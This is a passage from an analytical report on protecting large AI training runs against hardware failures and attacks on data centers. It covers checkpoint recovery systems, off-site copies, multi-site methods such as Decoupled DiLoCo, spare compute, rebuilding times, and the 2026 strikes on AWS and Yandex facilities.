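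*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swaps a spare machine into the job while the other machines wait, which avoids a full restart. The spare gets the weights from healthy groups and the optimizer state from a copy in another machine's memory. These copies caused no measurable slowdown. Recovery took 17 seconds with 32 chips and 30 seconds with 512, and most of the increase came from reconnecting the chips.

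*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system for recovering from failures that stop the training program but leave the hardware usable. A separate program on the same machine holds the training state in memory, and a second copy of the training program stands ready to continue from it. Such failures seem to be common, though estimates vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 23% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and that it could resolve 73% in a study of 256 chips. They simulated clusters of up to 131,072 chips with a failure every ten minutes. When all the failures left the hardware usable, Leto spent 95–96% of the time on productive training, compared with 83–85% for the best alternative. When none did, Leto was slightly worse than the alternative.

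| System | Where the copies are | Test | Recovery time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFTrainer | Neighbor's memory | 128 chips | 29 seconds | 994 seconds |
| TierCheck | Own memory, neighbor's memory, remote storage | 16 chips | 9 seconds after a software failure, 18 after losing a machine, 24–26 after losing a rack | 33–64 seconds |
| PHOENIX | Another machine's memory | Up to 512 chips | Under 40 seconds | 150 seconds |
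| Leto | Same machine's memory | 64 chips | 16–19 seconds | 88 seconds |

The recovery times are not directly comparable, because each test counted different steps. TierCheck's figures, for example, cover loading the checkpoint and repeating lost work but not finding a new machine. All the tests were far smaller than a frontier run. Since reconnecting 98,000 chips took Meta about 200 seconds, a recovery that needs 30 seconds on 512 chips could well need minutes at that scale. The potential gain is still large. With a failure every 18 minutes, cutting the restart from ten minutes to two would reduce the share of time lost to restarts from more than half to 11%.

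*FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight recovery methods across seven ways of dividing training among chips and found none that was best in all of them. In one common arrangement, saving to disk slowed training by 0.5%, and copying to another machine's memory slowed it by 3.8%. They estimate that restoring the state takes 155 milliseconds from disk and 17 from memory. But reconnecting the chips takes seconds in both cases, so copying to memory would save time overall only if failures came every few seconds. In other arrangements, copying to memory slowed training by as much as 176%. The chips in their version wait for the copy to finish, while PHOENIX avoids this slowdown by copying during the computation.

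The percentages may not apply to a large cluster, because the tests used only eight chips and most of the recovery times are estimates. One finding probably does apply. Six of eight configurations stopped when a single worker process crashed, and the remaining workers took about ten minutes to detect the crash. The two configurations that kept going don't wait for every worker at every step, much like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. The ten-minute delay came from a default time limit in the training software. When Aljbab and Barrak changed it to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds. Too short a limit can cause needless restarts because a slow machine then looks like a dead one, but an owner can test this setting for almost nothing.

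### Copies that survive the loss of a site

Copies in the memory of nearby machines work well against ordinary breakdowns because machines usually fail one at a time. Xie and colleagues calculate that if failures are independent and each piece of the optimizer state has one extra copy, the chance of losing both copies of any piece during a run of 100,000 steps is about 1 in 78,000. They also consider racks or network switches that fail as a unit, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per step. In that case, the expected number of such losses over the run is 0.13, even with the two copies in different racks. A second extra copy in a third rack makes that number negligible again.

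That calculation assumes that the racks fail independently, but an attack that cuts power to the whole site clears all their memory at once. TierCheck places the neighbor's copy in the same rack because nearby copies are faster and rack failures are rare. Han and colleagues rely on remote storage for those cases, but "remote" in this kind of work means storage reached over a network, which may be in the next room. Their recovery time of 24–26 seconds for a lost rack also assumes that the power is back on and the same machines work again.

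The owner therefore needs a copy in a different place. If the site is destroyed while a copy is on its way, that copy is lost too, so:

longest rollback loss = interval between off-site copies + time to send one

A reasonable rule is to keep this sum below about 1% of the outage that losing the site would cause. For a 40-day outage, the limit is 9.6 hours. Sending the 5.6-terabyte checkpoint over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second takes:

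5.6 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 4,480 seconds, or 75 minutes

With a copy every six hours, at most 7.25 hours of work can be lost, which meets the rule. The 28-terabyte checkpoint of a 2-trillion-weight model would take 6.2 hours to send over the same line, too long for a six-hour schedule. A line ten times as fast would cut that to 37 minutes.

Missing the 1% target adds little to the expected loss. If the site has a 5% chance of destruction during the run, the expected rollback loss is 13 minutes with copies every six hours and 40 minutes with daily copies. An owner who follows Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard and sends encrypted disks by courier once a day therefore loses less than half an hour more expected progress than one who makes copies every six hours, plus whatever the courier's travel time adds.

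Storage is cheap as well. The daily copies kept in case of tampering, plus the last four six-hourly copies, come to about 580 terabytes by the end of a hundred-day run. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing this growing collection costs about $20,000 over the run. A cluster of 16,384 chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour costs $33,000 an hour, so the storage costs less than 40 minutes of computing. Moving old checkpoints to slower disks can reduce the bill, and *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a system that does this.

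One off-site location is usually enough, since each additional one increases the risk of theft. The copies there need encryption, a key available away from the main site, and separate credentials for deleting them.

The second site also needs things that the checkpoint leaves out. A checkpoint records the run's position in the training data but doesn't contain the data. A set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes and would take 13 hours to send over the 10-gigabit line. The owner has to send it only once, before the run begins. The site also needs the exact versions of the training software, along with the settings and any later changes to them.

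### Why a restore needs rehearsal

An owner who has never restored from an off-site copy doesn't know whether it works. *GoCkpt* (2025) lists corrupted checkpoints among the problems behind more than 105 restarts of Meta's OPT-175B, which was trained in 33 days on 992 chips. The software can also fail when the files are intact. When Aljbab and Barrak crashed two workers at once, most of the configurations they tested never resumed, even with methods that kept two extra copies of the state, because the software could not reconnect the surviving chips.

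Restoring a checkpoint at another site is harder because its files match the way the original cluster divided the model among its chips, and the replacement cluster will probably have a different number of chips. Some storage formats avoid this problem by saving the state in a form that doesn't depend on the division. The owner should choose such a format before the run starts, to avoid converting terabytes of state during an emergency, when a bug would delay recovery.

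A useful rehearsal loads the off-site copy on different hardware, with a different number of chips, and uses only the passwords, keys and software available at the second site. The staff then repeat some steps from the original run and compare the model's prediction errors with the original ones. The errors won't match exactly, but a jump would mean that part of the state is missing or wrong. The state of a 400-billion-weight model fills the memory of at least 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs more room. A four-hour rehearsal on 512 chips would cost about $4,000 at the assumed price. It is worth doing early in the run and again after any major software change.

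Operators can't learn from a small rehearsal how long a full restart will take, because the time to reconnect depends on the number of chips. They can measure it during planned maintenance. Llama 3's operators could have done so at many of its 47 planned stops by restarting the whole cluster from an off-site copy. They could have transferred the copy back beforehand to avoid leaving 16,384 chips idle during the download.

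## Spreading one training run over several sites

An off-site checkpoint restores a run only if enough chips are free to load it. One way to ensure this is to train at several sites from the start, so that the others can continue if one fails. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this distributed training when a central organization coordinates it, though other writers call it decentralized. Whether the remaining sites can continue depends on how much the training method makes them rely on each other.

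### Why synchronous training ties the sites together

In a synchronous run, the sites have to exchange gradients at every step. For a model with 400 billion weights, the gradients take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. A 10-gigabit line would take 640 seconds to carry them. Since a normal step takes about 20 seconds, the chips would be idle 97% of the time.

Faster links can make synchronous training across distant sites practical. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a synchronous run on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each step takes 4.8 seconds, including a quarter of a second allowed for the exchange between sites. Signals cross the route in 24 milliseconds, so distance adds little delay. The example model has 72 trillion weights, and neighboring sites would need a link of 6 petabits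 per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Training would take at most 5% longer.

But the run would still need every site at every step. If each of the 23 sites had an independent 1% chance of going down during the run, there would be a 21% chance that at least one did. The links between sites could also fail.

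*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's training system responds to a local failure by dropping the affected "slice", a block of chips, and continuing with the rest. Reconfiguring takes tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy replacements would take ten minutes or more, and the run keeps about 97% of its speed while the slice recovers. This method, called elastic data-parallel training, could in principle drop a whole site in the same way, provided the other sites hold complete copies of the model. However, every chip still stops during each reconfiguration, and a very large cluster reconfigures often.

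### Local steps and occasional merging

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, removes the need to exchange anything at most steps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave each group of chips, or worker, its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each worker trains alone for H steps, usually 500, and then calculates how far its weights have moved:

Δ_i = shared weights at the start − weights of worker i after H steps

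The workers average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. Every worker then starts again from the updated weights. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the new shared value to 0.92. Plain averaging gave poor results, so DiLoCo also takes earlier merges into account and moves the weight further when those merges moved the weight in the same direction.

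With eight workers and a model of 150 million weights, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Synchronous training with the same computing and training data reached 15.30 and sent 500 times as much data between workers. A third run used the same amount of computing for eight times as many small updates, one after another. It took eight times as long but reached 14.72, which shows that DiLoCo does not get the most learning out of each unit of computing.

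Two of the tests resemble the effects of an attack. In one, each worker missed half of its merges at random, and perplexity rose by only 2.1%. In the other, the number of workers changed during training. A run that went from eight workers to four halfway through ended up about as good as one that went from four to eight, so quality depended on the total amount of computing and hardly at all on its timing. The drop from eight workers to four is the closest any of these experiments comes to the permanent loss of a site. However, the largest model had 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of leading models at the time.

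DiLoCo sends less data overall, but it sends everything at once while the workers wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) merged the model one fragment at a time, let the workers keep training while the data traveled, and compressed each number to four bits. In their simulation of a model with 100 billion weights, chips could spend 95% of their time computing with a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 300 gigabits per second. The models they actually trained had up to 4 billion weights and were about as good as those trained the ordinary way. But every worker still had to take part in every merge, so one failed site would have stopped the others.

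### Learners, the syncer and the quorum

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes that last dependence. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls each independent group of chips a learner. Each learner has a full copy of the model and never waits for the others. A central "syncer" keeps the global version of the weights and merges the learners' work into it.

In the experiments, the model is split into 24 fragments and the syncer merges one at each step, so each fragment is merged once every 24 steps. For each merge, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress. It then collects the fragment from those learners, combines their changes and sends the result to every learner. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment with the result and continues training. The quorum is usually one, so a single surviving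 learner is enough to keep the run going.

Learners that have done more work count for more. The weight given to each one is:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

A learner that has lost half its chips processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps, so it counts a quarter as much.

A quorum of one has a drawback, because the syncer could proceed with the first learner to report and leave out others that are only seconds behind. The grace window deals with this by using time when the syncer would otherwise be idle. Each merge has two training steps in which to finish, so the spare time is:

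slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge)

With 20-second steps, a quorum after 5 seconds and a 10-second merge, the slack is 25 seconds. The syncer waits for part of that time, and any learner that reports during the wait joins the merge.

The Google team trained a small model with and without the grace window, on eight learners that used two generations of chips and ran at different speeds. Waiting for all eight gave an average score of 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on vision tests, but goodput fell to 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput was 100% but the scores dropped to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding the window kept goodput at 100% and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

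A learner that stops briefly can resume with slightly old weights, which the normal merges soon replace. After a longer absence it has to catch up first:

1. It reconnects to the syncer and notes the time stamp on the first fragment it receives.
2. It asks a healthy learner for a copy of its weights and optimizer state. The healthy learner sends them once it has seen the same time stamp, and keeps training.
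3. The returning learner stores the updates that arrive during the transfer, applies them at the end and rejoins.

A new learner can join in the same way, so a replacement site could enter the run partway through. The rest of the run has to wait if the transfer takes more than 24 steps, which is eight minutes with 20-second steps. Sending the 5.6-terabyte state of a 400-billion-weight model in that time takes about 93 gigabits per second. The transfer would take 75 minutes over a shared 10-gigabit line, so rejoining requires a much faster connection than training does.

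Checkpoints remain the fallback if too much of the system fails at once. If learners saved independently, their files could be inconsistent with each other, and in the worst case the run would have to start over from the beginning. The syncer therefore starts each checkpoint and sends the learners a marker that triggers their saves. The checkpoint leaves out failed learners, which catch up from a peer after the restart.

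### Goodput and model quality

The Google team tested this design against simulated breakdowns. They assumed each chip is interrupted once a year, at random. A failed chip takes its whole slice out of the run, and the slice returns after a random delay. The run loses tens of seconds each time the number of working slices changes.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
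|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Splitting a run into several learners improves goodput because a failure interrupts one learner instead of the whole cluster. M learners have roughly the same goodput as a single elastic run with 1/M as many chips. For example, eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips have the same 88% goodput as one on 150,000. With 2.4 million chips, an elastic run makes progress only 42% of the time, whereas with four or more learners, at least one is training 99% of the time.

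These are harsh conditions. At one interruption per chip per year, 2.4 million chips have a failure every 13 seconds and 150,000 have one every three and a half minutes. Meta's 100,000-chip cluster had one every 18 minutes. Under conditions like Meta's, the gain over elastic training would probably be smaller than the ten points in the first column. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), includes a chart that compares 88% goodput with 27% for conventional training without elasticity. Google's own elastic method reaches 58% in the same simulation.

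Higher goodput is worth having only if the model learns as much from each step. The team trained real models while removing chips according to the simulated failures. The largest test of this kind used a model with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens:

| Training method | Simulated failures | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | None | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic | 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 |
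| Decoupled, 8 learners | None | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are small, and neither method is consistently better. In shorter runs without failures, the decoupled models were slightly better on text but worse on vision, by 2.1 points at 5 billion weights and 0.9 at 9 billion. After further training to follow instructions, decoupled 5-billion-weight models did better at mathematics and worse on a test of knowledge. A small model also did somewhat worse with sixteen learners than with eight, so the 86% in the goodput table may come with lower model quality.

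An earlier estimate is less favorable to decoupling. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research on the original DiLoCo in which going from one worker to eight had the same effect as dividing the available compute by 1.5. If goodput is divided by 1.5, eight learners would have an effective 59% with 1.2 million chips, about the same as the 58% for elastic training. With 150,000 chips they would have 65%, far below the 88% for elastic training.

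Google's results make a penalty of that size unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. In a test with 2 billion weights, training the ordinary model on five times as many tokens raised its text score by 2.7 points. At that rate, wasting a third of the computing should lower the score by about 0.7 points, yet after 1.3 trillion tokens the decoupled model was 0.4 points ahead. Wasting a tenth would lower it by less than 0.2 points, too little to detect in scores that vary this much. With 150,000 chips, a loss of just over 10% would cancel the whole gain in goodput. Nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale that would settle the question.

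The bandwidth savings are much clearer. In the simulation, training a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centers requires 198 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 0.84 with Decoupled DiLoCo and compressed updates. If the requirement grows in proportion to model size and shrinks as steps get longer, the same method would need about 3.4 gigabits per second for a 400-billion-weight model with 20-second steps.

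Google also ran the system over real distances, training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States. Douillard gives the speed of the links between them as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Steps took about as long as with all eight learners in one data center, while ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, since a developer planning a large synchronous run would buy faster links. Still, the run shows that ordinary connections between data centers are enough for a model of this size.

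### The loss of a whole site

All the simulated failures were random faults in individual chips, and the failed hardware came back. Douillard reports that training also continued after the loss of entire learners, which rejoined later. Neither test simulated the destruction of a site, which would remove thousands of chips at once and keep that capacity offline for months.

An owner who wants protection from attack should count separate sites rather than learners, because several learners can share a site. Sixteen learners on one campus would have excellent goodput but no protection against losing the campus. In Google's multi-region run, three of the eight learners were in the western United States, so an event that disabled all three would have removed three-eighths of the capacity.

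Suppose the eight learners are at eight equal sites, and one site is out for 40 days. The other seven continue at seven-eighths of the original speed, so the run loses 5 days instead of 40. The only work that needs repeating is what the missing learner had not yet merged. That is at most 24 of its steps, equivalent to about a minute of work by all eight learners.

An elastic synchronous run that managed to drop the site would also lose 5 days, plus tens of seconds for the change. So when a single site is lost, most of the benefit comes from having complete copies of the model elsewhere and software that can continue without the lost copy. Compared with such a run, Decoupled DiLoCo handles frequent small failures better and can use slow links.

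### The syncer and the links as targets

Every learner depends on the syncer to merge its work, so the syncer is an obvious part to protect. The paper describes three protections. The syncer runs on CPU-only machines, which have fewer parts that are likely to fail. It is split into shards, one per learner, and each shard keeps working when its learner is absent. Every checkpoint also includes the syncer's state.

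All three measures suit ordinary breakdowns better than attacks. Reliable machines do not help if someone destroys the building, and the paper reports no test in which the syncer itself fails. If all the shards are in one building, that building is a single point of failure for the merging. If each site has one shard and every merge needs all of them, the loss of any site could stop the merging, which is the same weakness a synchronous run has.

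Losing the syncer may do little harm if the owner can replace it quickly. The learners don't wait for it, so they would keep training separately, and their copies of the model would slowly drift apart. In the original DiLoCo tests, merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. With 20-second steps, 1,000 steps take about five and a half hours. If larger models behave similarly, the owner would have several hours to start a new syncer before the delay did much harm.

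The owner can prepare for losing the main syncer by keeping a standby at another site. The standby needs no AI chips, and its cost would be trivial next to that of a learner. A syncer stores the global weights and one running average for each of them, which comes to 3.2 terabytes for a 400-billion-weight model at four bytes per number. The owner should rehearse the switch by shutting down the main syncer during the run, since Google's published tests don't show what happens when it fails.

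The links are less of a weakness than in a synchronous run, because a learner that loses its connection keeps training. The DiLoCo workers still trained well when they missed half their merges, but those misses were random and mostly short. After a long cut, a learner would probably have to copy a peer's state to rejoin, which would discard the work it had done alone. Since training needs only a few gigabits per second, the owner could keep an ordinary internet connection as a backup, which would not be possible for a dedicated link of 6 petabits per second.

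A serious fault in Pathways could still disable every site at once, because this Google system assigns the hardware and manages the flow of data for all the learners and the syncer. Merging also spreads tampering, because a corrupted update from one site reaches all the others within 24 steps.

The syncer can help engineers investigate such tampering by recording which learners took part in each merge and when each update arrived. With this record, engineers can replay the run and get bit-for-bit identical weights. That would remove the ordinary variation that makes it hard to audit a run by repeating parts of it.

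### What dispersal costs

Apart from any loss of learning efficiency, the owner has to pay for links, engineering and protection. A company that is already building several large data centers can afford the links, but spending on fiber can far exceed Epoch AI's figure of $410 million. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, though those links presumably carry much more than training traffic. Epoch AI is more concerned about complexity, including managing checkpoints and scheduling across sites, getting permits in several states, and finding skilled workers in each place.

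More sites also mean more perimeters to protect. If the attacker's effort equals the owner's whole protection budget and the contest intensity is 1, an attacker who concentrates on one of eight equally protected sites succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 50% when the whole run is at one site. The expected loss of capacity still drops from 50% to 11%, provided the run can continue without the lost site. Dispersal brings no such gain against an attacker who can strike all eight sites.

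Guarding eight sites to the same standard as one could cost up to eight times as much. Every site needs its own guards, fences and shielded rooms, but spending on the security system's design and the software that enforces it grows more slowly.

Every learner also holds a complete copy of the weights. If each copy has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one of eight is stolen is 34%. The traffic between sites also conflicts with caps on outgoing data. The merges would need 3.4 gigabits per second, which is 340 times the cap of 10 megabits per second that would make stealing the weights take a week.

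### Who trains across sites, and why

Google has spread training runs over several sites the longest. *Gemini* (2023) describes synchronous training of the first Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centers. Each large block of chips split the model among its chips, and the blocks split the data among themselves. Google kept some spare hardware ready to replace failed machines, and goodput for the largest job reached 97%. For Gemini 2.5, Google used several pods of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives that run's goodput as 93% and notes that the 97% was achieved at a smaller scale. Epoch AI describes the data centers for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings, so one regional event might well have affected them all.

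OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on more than one cluster. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that the computing the company needed "was not available as part of one cluster". Tootoonchian, who was discussing breakdowns rather than attacks, also said the next tenfold increase in scale would require fault tolerance, mainly to reduce the work of keeping such a large run going.

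Training over longer distances is more recent. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested training of a 340-billion-weight model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents the network as a way to train new models at a previously impossible scale, and TechInformed lists OpenAI and Microsoft's own superintelligence team among its users. These announcements establish that the sites are connected and how Microsoft intends to use them, but they are weaker evidence that any particular frontier model has trained at both.

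The stated reasons for spreading training over several sites are mostly power and scale. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed* reports that the CTO, Mark Russinovich, expected training to spread across data centers because single sites were nearing the limits of the power grid. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes him as saying that training now takes several data centers' worth of infrastructure. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that linked sites let the company move different kinds of work around and keep more of its chips busy.

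Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion on economic grounds, expecting developers to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough electricity and to spread out only at around 10 gigawatts. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid already take over 55 months, so several smaller sites may be ready sooner than one huge one. Resilience appears as a motive mainly in research, where Epoch AI attributes Google's and Meta's interest in multi-site training to fault tolerance and the reuse of older chips.

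Sites chosen for their electricity aren't necessarily good for defense. They may be close together, share a network operator or depend on the same control software. An owner who already has several campuses would still need a standby syncer, separate controls at each campus and training software that can continue if a site is lost. Without these, the extra sites could make the run easier to stop.

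## Spare compute and the loss of whole sites

If an attack disables the only site of a training run, no learners survive to continue it. The owner then has to move the run to spare compute, which is any hardware outside the run that can take it over, whether that hardware was idle or doing other work. Without spare compute, the outage lasts until the owner rebuilds the site.

### Where spare chips can come from

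The fastest spare is an idle second cluster with the software installed and the training data and latest checkpoint already on its disks. Once somebody decides to switch, it could take over in about the time of an ordinary restart, which took up to ten minutes at Meta. It is also the most expensive option. Keeping 16,384 chips idle costs $287 million a year at the $2 per chip-hour assumed for the rehearsal.

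A developer gives up much less by drawing spare compute from its own experiments. They often run on machines built for training, and they can save their state and stop within minutes without customers noticing. This delays research, but only if the main site goes down. Experimental clusters on the same campus can't serve as a backup, because they would probably go down too.

The developer could also divert machines that serve users. If each of those chips earns $5 an hour and the run needs 16,384 of them for 60 days, the developer loses $118 million in revenue. If the chance of needing them is 5% a year, the expected cost is $5.9 million a year, about a fiftieth of the cost of an idle reserve. But diverting them takes longer than using an idle reserve, since staff have to move users elsewhere or turn them away, install the training software and test the network. Machines that serve users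 may also be scattered over many buildings without fast links between them. The run would then have to change to a method like Decoupled DiLoCo partway through, and the developer should test that change before an emergency.

The owner can also contract with an outside provider. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price to hold 16,384 chips in reserve, the owner pays $29 million a year, plus $47 million if it uses them for 60 days. Without a reservation, the owner may not find free chips. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company, on how scarce computing capacity is. A contract also puts a copy of the weights on the provider's machines, which adds another place they could be stolen from.

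A reserve contract could also fail in the situation the owner bought it for if it classes attacks as force majeure. After drones hit its data centers in October 2026, the Russian internet company Yandex changed its user agreement to class attacks with drones, missiles and other weapons this way, and disclaimed liability for the consequences, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*.

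The chips may survive the loss of their building. An owner with an empty hall that already has power and cooling can then move the machines there. Such a hall costs far less than a second cluster, because chips make up most of a cluster's price.

| Source of chips | Cost before an attack | Cost of 60 days' use | Likely time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle cluster | $287 million a year | Nothing extra | Under an hour |
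| Own experiments | Rehearsals | 60 days of delayed research | Hours |
| Machines serving users | Rehearsals | $118 million in lost revenue | Hours to days |
| Reserved contract | $29 million a year | $47 million | Days |
| Surviving chips in an empty hall | The hall and its power supply | Moving and reinstalling | Weeks |

The costs are for 16,384 chips at the assumed prices. The takeover times are rough estimates that assume the owner has prepared. An owner who starts looking for a provider after the attack should expect takeover to take weeks longer.

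### How large a spare has to be

A spare cluster smaller than the original can still save most of the delay, because the run may finish on it before anybody rebuilds the site. If the spare has a share s of the original computing power and the run finishes there:

delay = time to take over + days of work left × (1/s − 1)

Suppose an attack leaves 40 days of work to do, rebuilding takes 180 days and the takeover takes three.

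| Spare as a share of the original cluster | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 180 days |
| 10% | 162 days |
| 25% | 123 days |
| 50% | 43 days |
| 100% | 3 days |

At 10%, the run is still unfinished when the original site returns, so it moves back and finishes at full speed. The first half of the spare capacity saves 137 days, and the second half saves only 40 more. With ten days of work left instead of 40, even a quarter-size spare would limit the delay to 33 days. An owner who can't afford a full-size spare should therefore arrange a partial one, and an owner who plans to borrow machines should count how many could move at short notice.

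These figures assume that speed is proportional to the number of chips. They also assume that the training software can handle the change, which also needs rehearsing.

### What sets the rebuilding time

A ruined site needs a building, electrical equipment, cooling and chips. The owner can order them all at once, so the slowest delivery sets the pace:

rebuilding time = longest delivery time + time to install and test

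Suppose transformers take 24 months to arrive, cooling equipment takes 10 and chips take 6, and installation then takes another 3. The site returns after 27 months. Paying for faster chip delivery would save no time, while a spare transformer in a warehouse would cut the total to 13 months. Cooling equipment would then be the last to arrive, and keeping spares of that too would cut the total to 9 months.

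Those delivery times are assumptions, but two years is realistic for the largest transformers, since suppliers have often quoted that or more in recent years. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, lists transformers, specialized metals and high-purity optics as parts with global supply chains and slow replacement cycles. The US government has treated the supply of grid equipment as a national security matter. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 President Trump issued two determinations covering grid and large-scale energy infrastructure under the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding essential industries. New factories take time to build, so an owner planning for 2027 shouldn't count on shorter waits.

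The slowest part to replace depends on the owner. For a Russian company, chips may be harder to replace than power transformers. Yandex's three supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, an American design that Russia can't easily buy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

Rebuilding on a new site could take even longer than repairs, since Epoch AI reports that large new grid connections take 55 months. A damaged site with a working connection is therefore valuable even if its buildings are worth little. But repairing it makes sense only if the attacker won't hit it again, and that was in doubt in both of the 2026 cases.

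### Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with separate power and network connections, far enough from the other zones that an accident in one should leave the others working. In early March 2026, during the first days of the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region.

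AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas.

AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and on September 15 it said that most had resumed operations elsewhere "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible". But it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. Early accounts had described one damaged site in Bahrain, but AWS now said that several zones were damaged. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage exceeded what the company's multi-zone services are designed to withstand.

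The other two UAE zones had not fully recovered either. A customer with copies in two UAE zones might still get the data back, but had already waited six months. A training checkpoint stored in a neighboring zone could likewise survive but be inaccessible.

Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that the struck sites were still offline in mid-September and that AWS promised only an update "in the coming months". Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* also notes that AWS gave no timeline.

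AWS had not restored these sites after more than six months, which supports the guess of six months to a year that Harris and Harris heard from one head of security. Lack of money can't explain the delay, since Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. But AWS had other reasons to wait, so the delay isn't an exact measure of how long repairs take. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if fighting resumed.

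### Yandex in October

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex followed Russian attacks that had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine since September 23. The first strike on Yandex hit Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8. It started a fire and shut down the data center there, which houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). One of them, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell to between 101st and 200th.

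The data center shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies defense companies, and it is unclear which of the two was the target. An owner choosing a site should therefore consider whether anything nearby is a likely target, because keeping a training run secret would not protect it from an attack aimed at a neighboring factory.

Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike. It said the same day that it had moved workloads to other data centers, which were operating normally (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). However, customers could not always create new cloud resources, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at around 70% of normal.

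The next day drones hit Yandex's Kaluga data center, which the company had called its most powerful in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). The strike completely disabled several modules but not the whole site. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reports that Yandex said it was very difficult to estimate when the equipment would work again.

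On October 11 a third strike halted the data center in Vladimir. More than 80 cloud services failed or had problems, including computing, databases and storage, according to The Moscow Times' *Дроны атаковали третий дата-центр «Яндекса» за неделю* (2026). Yandex's cloud platform switched to emergency mode. The analyst Eldar Murtazin took this to mean the company had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with three of its competitors.

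The strikes hit three of Yandex's six data centers in four days, halting two and disabling part of the third. Reports differ on whether the company had five data centers or six, but six is the better count for October 2026. Meduza names three that escaped attack: one in Ivanteyevka, one in Mytishchi and a second one in the Vladimir region. The second Vladimir site is probably the new data center that Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* announced for 2026, and Antoniuk, who counts five, probably leaves it out.

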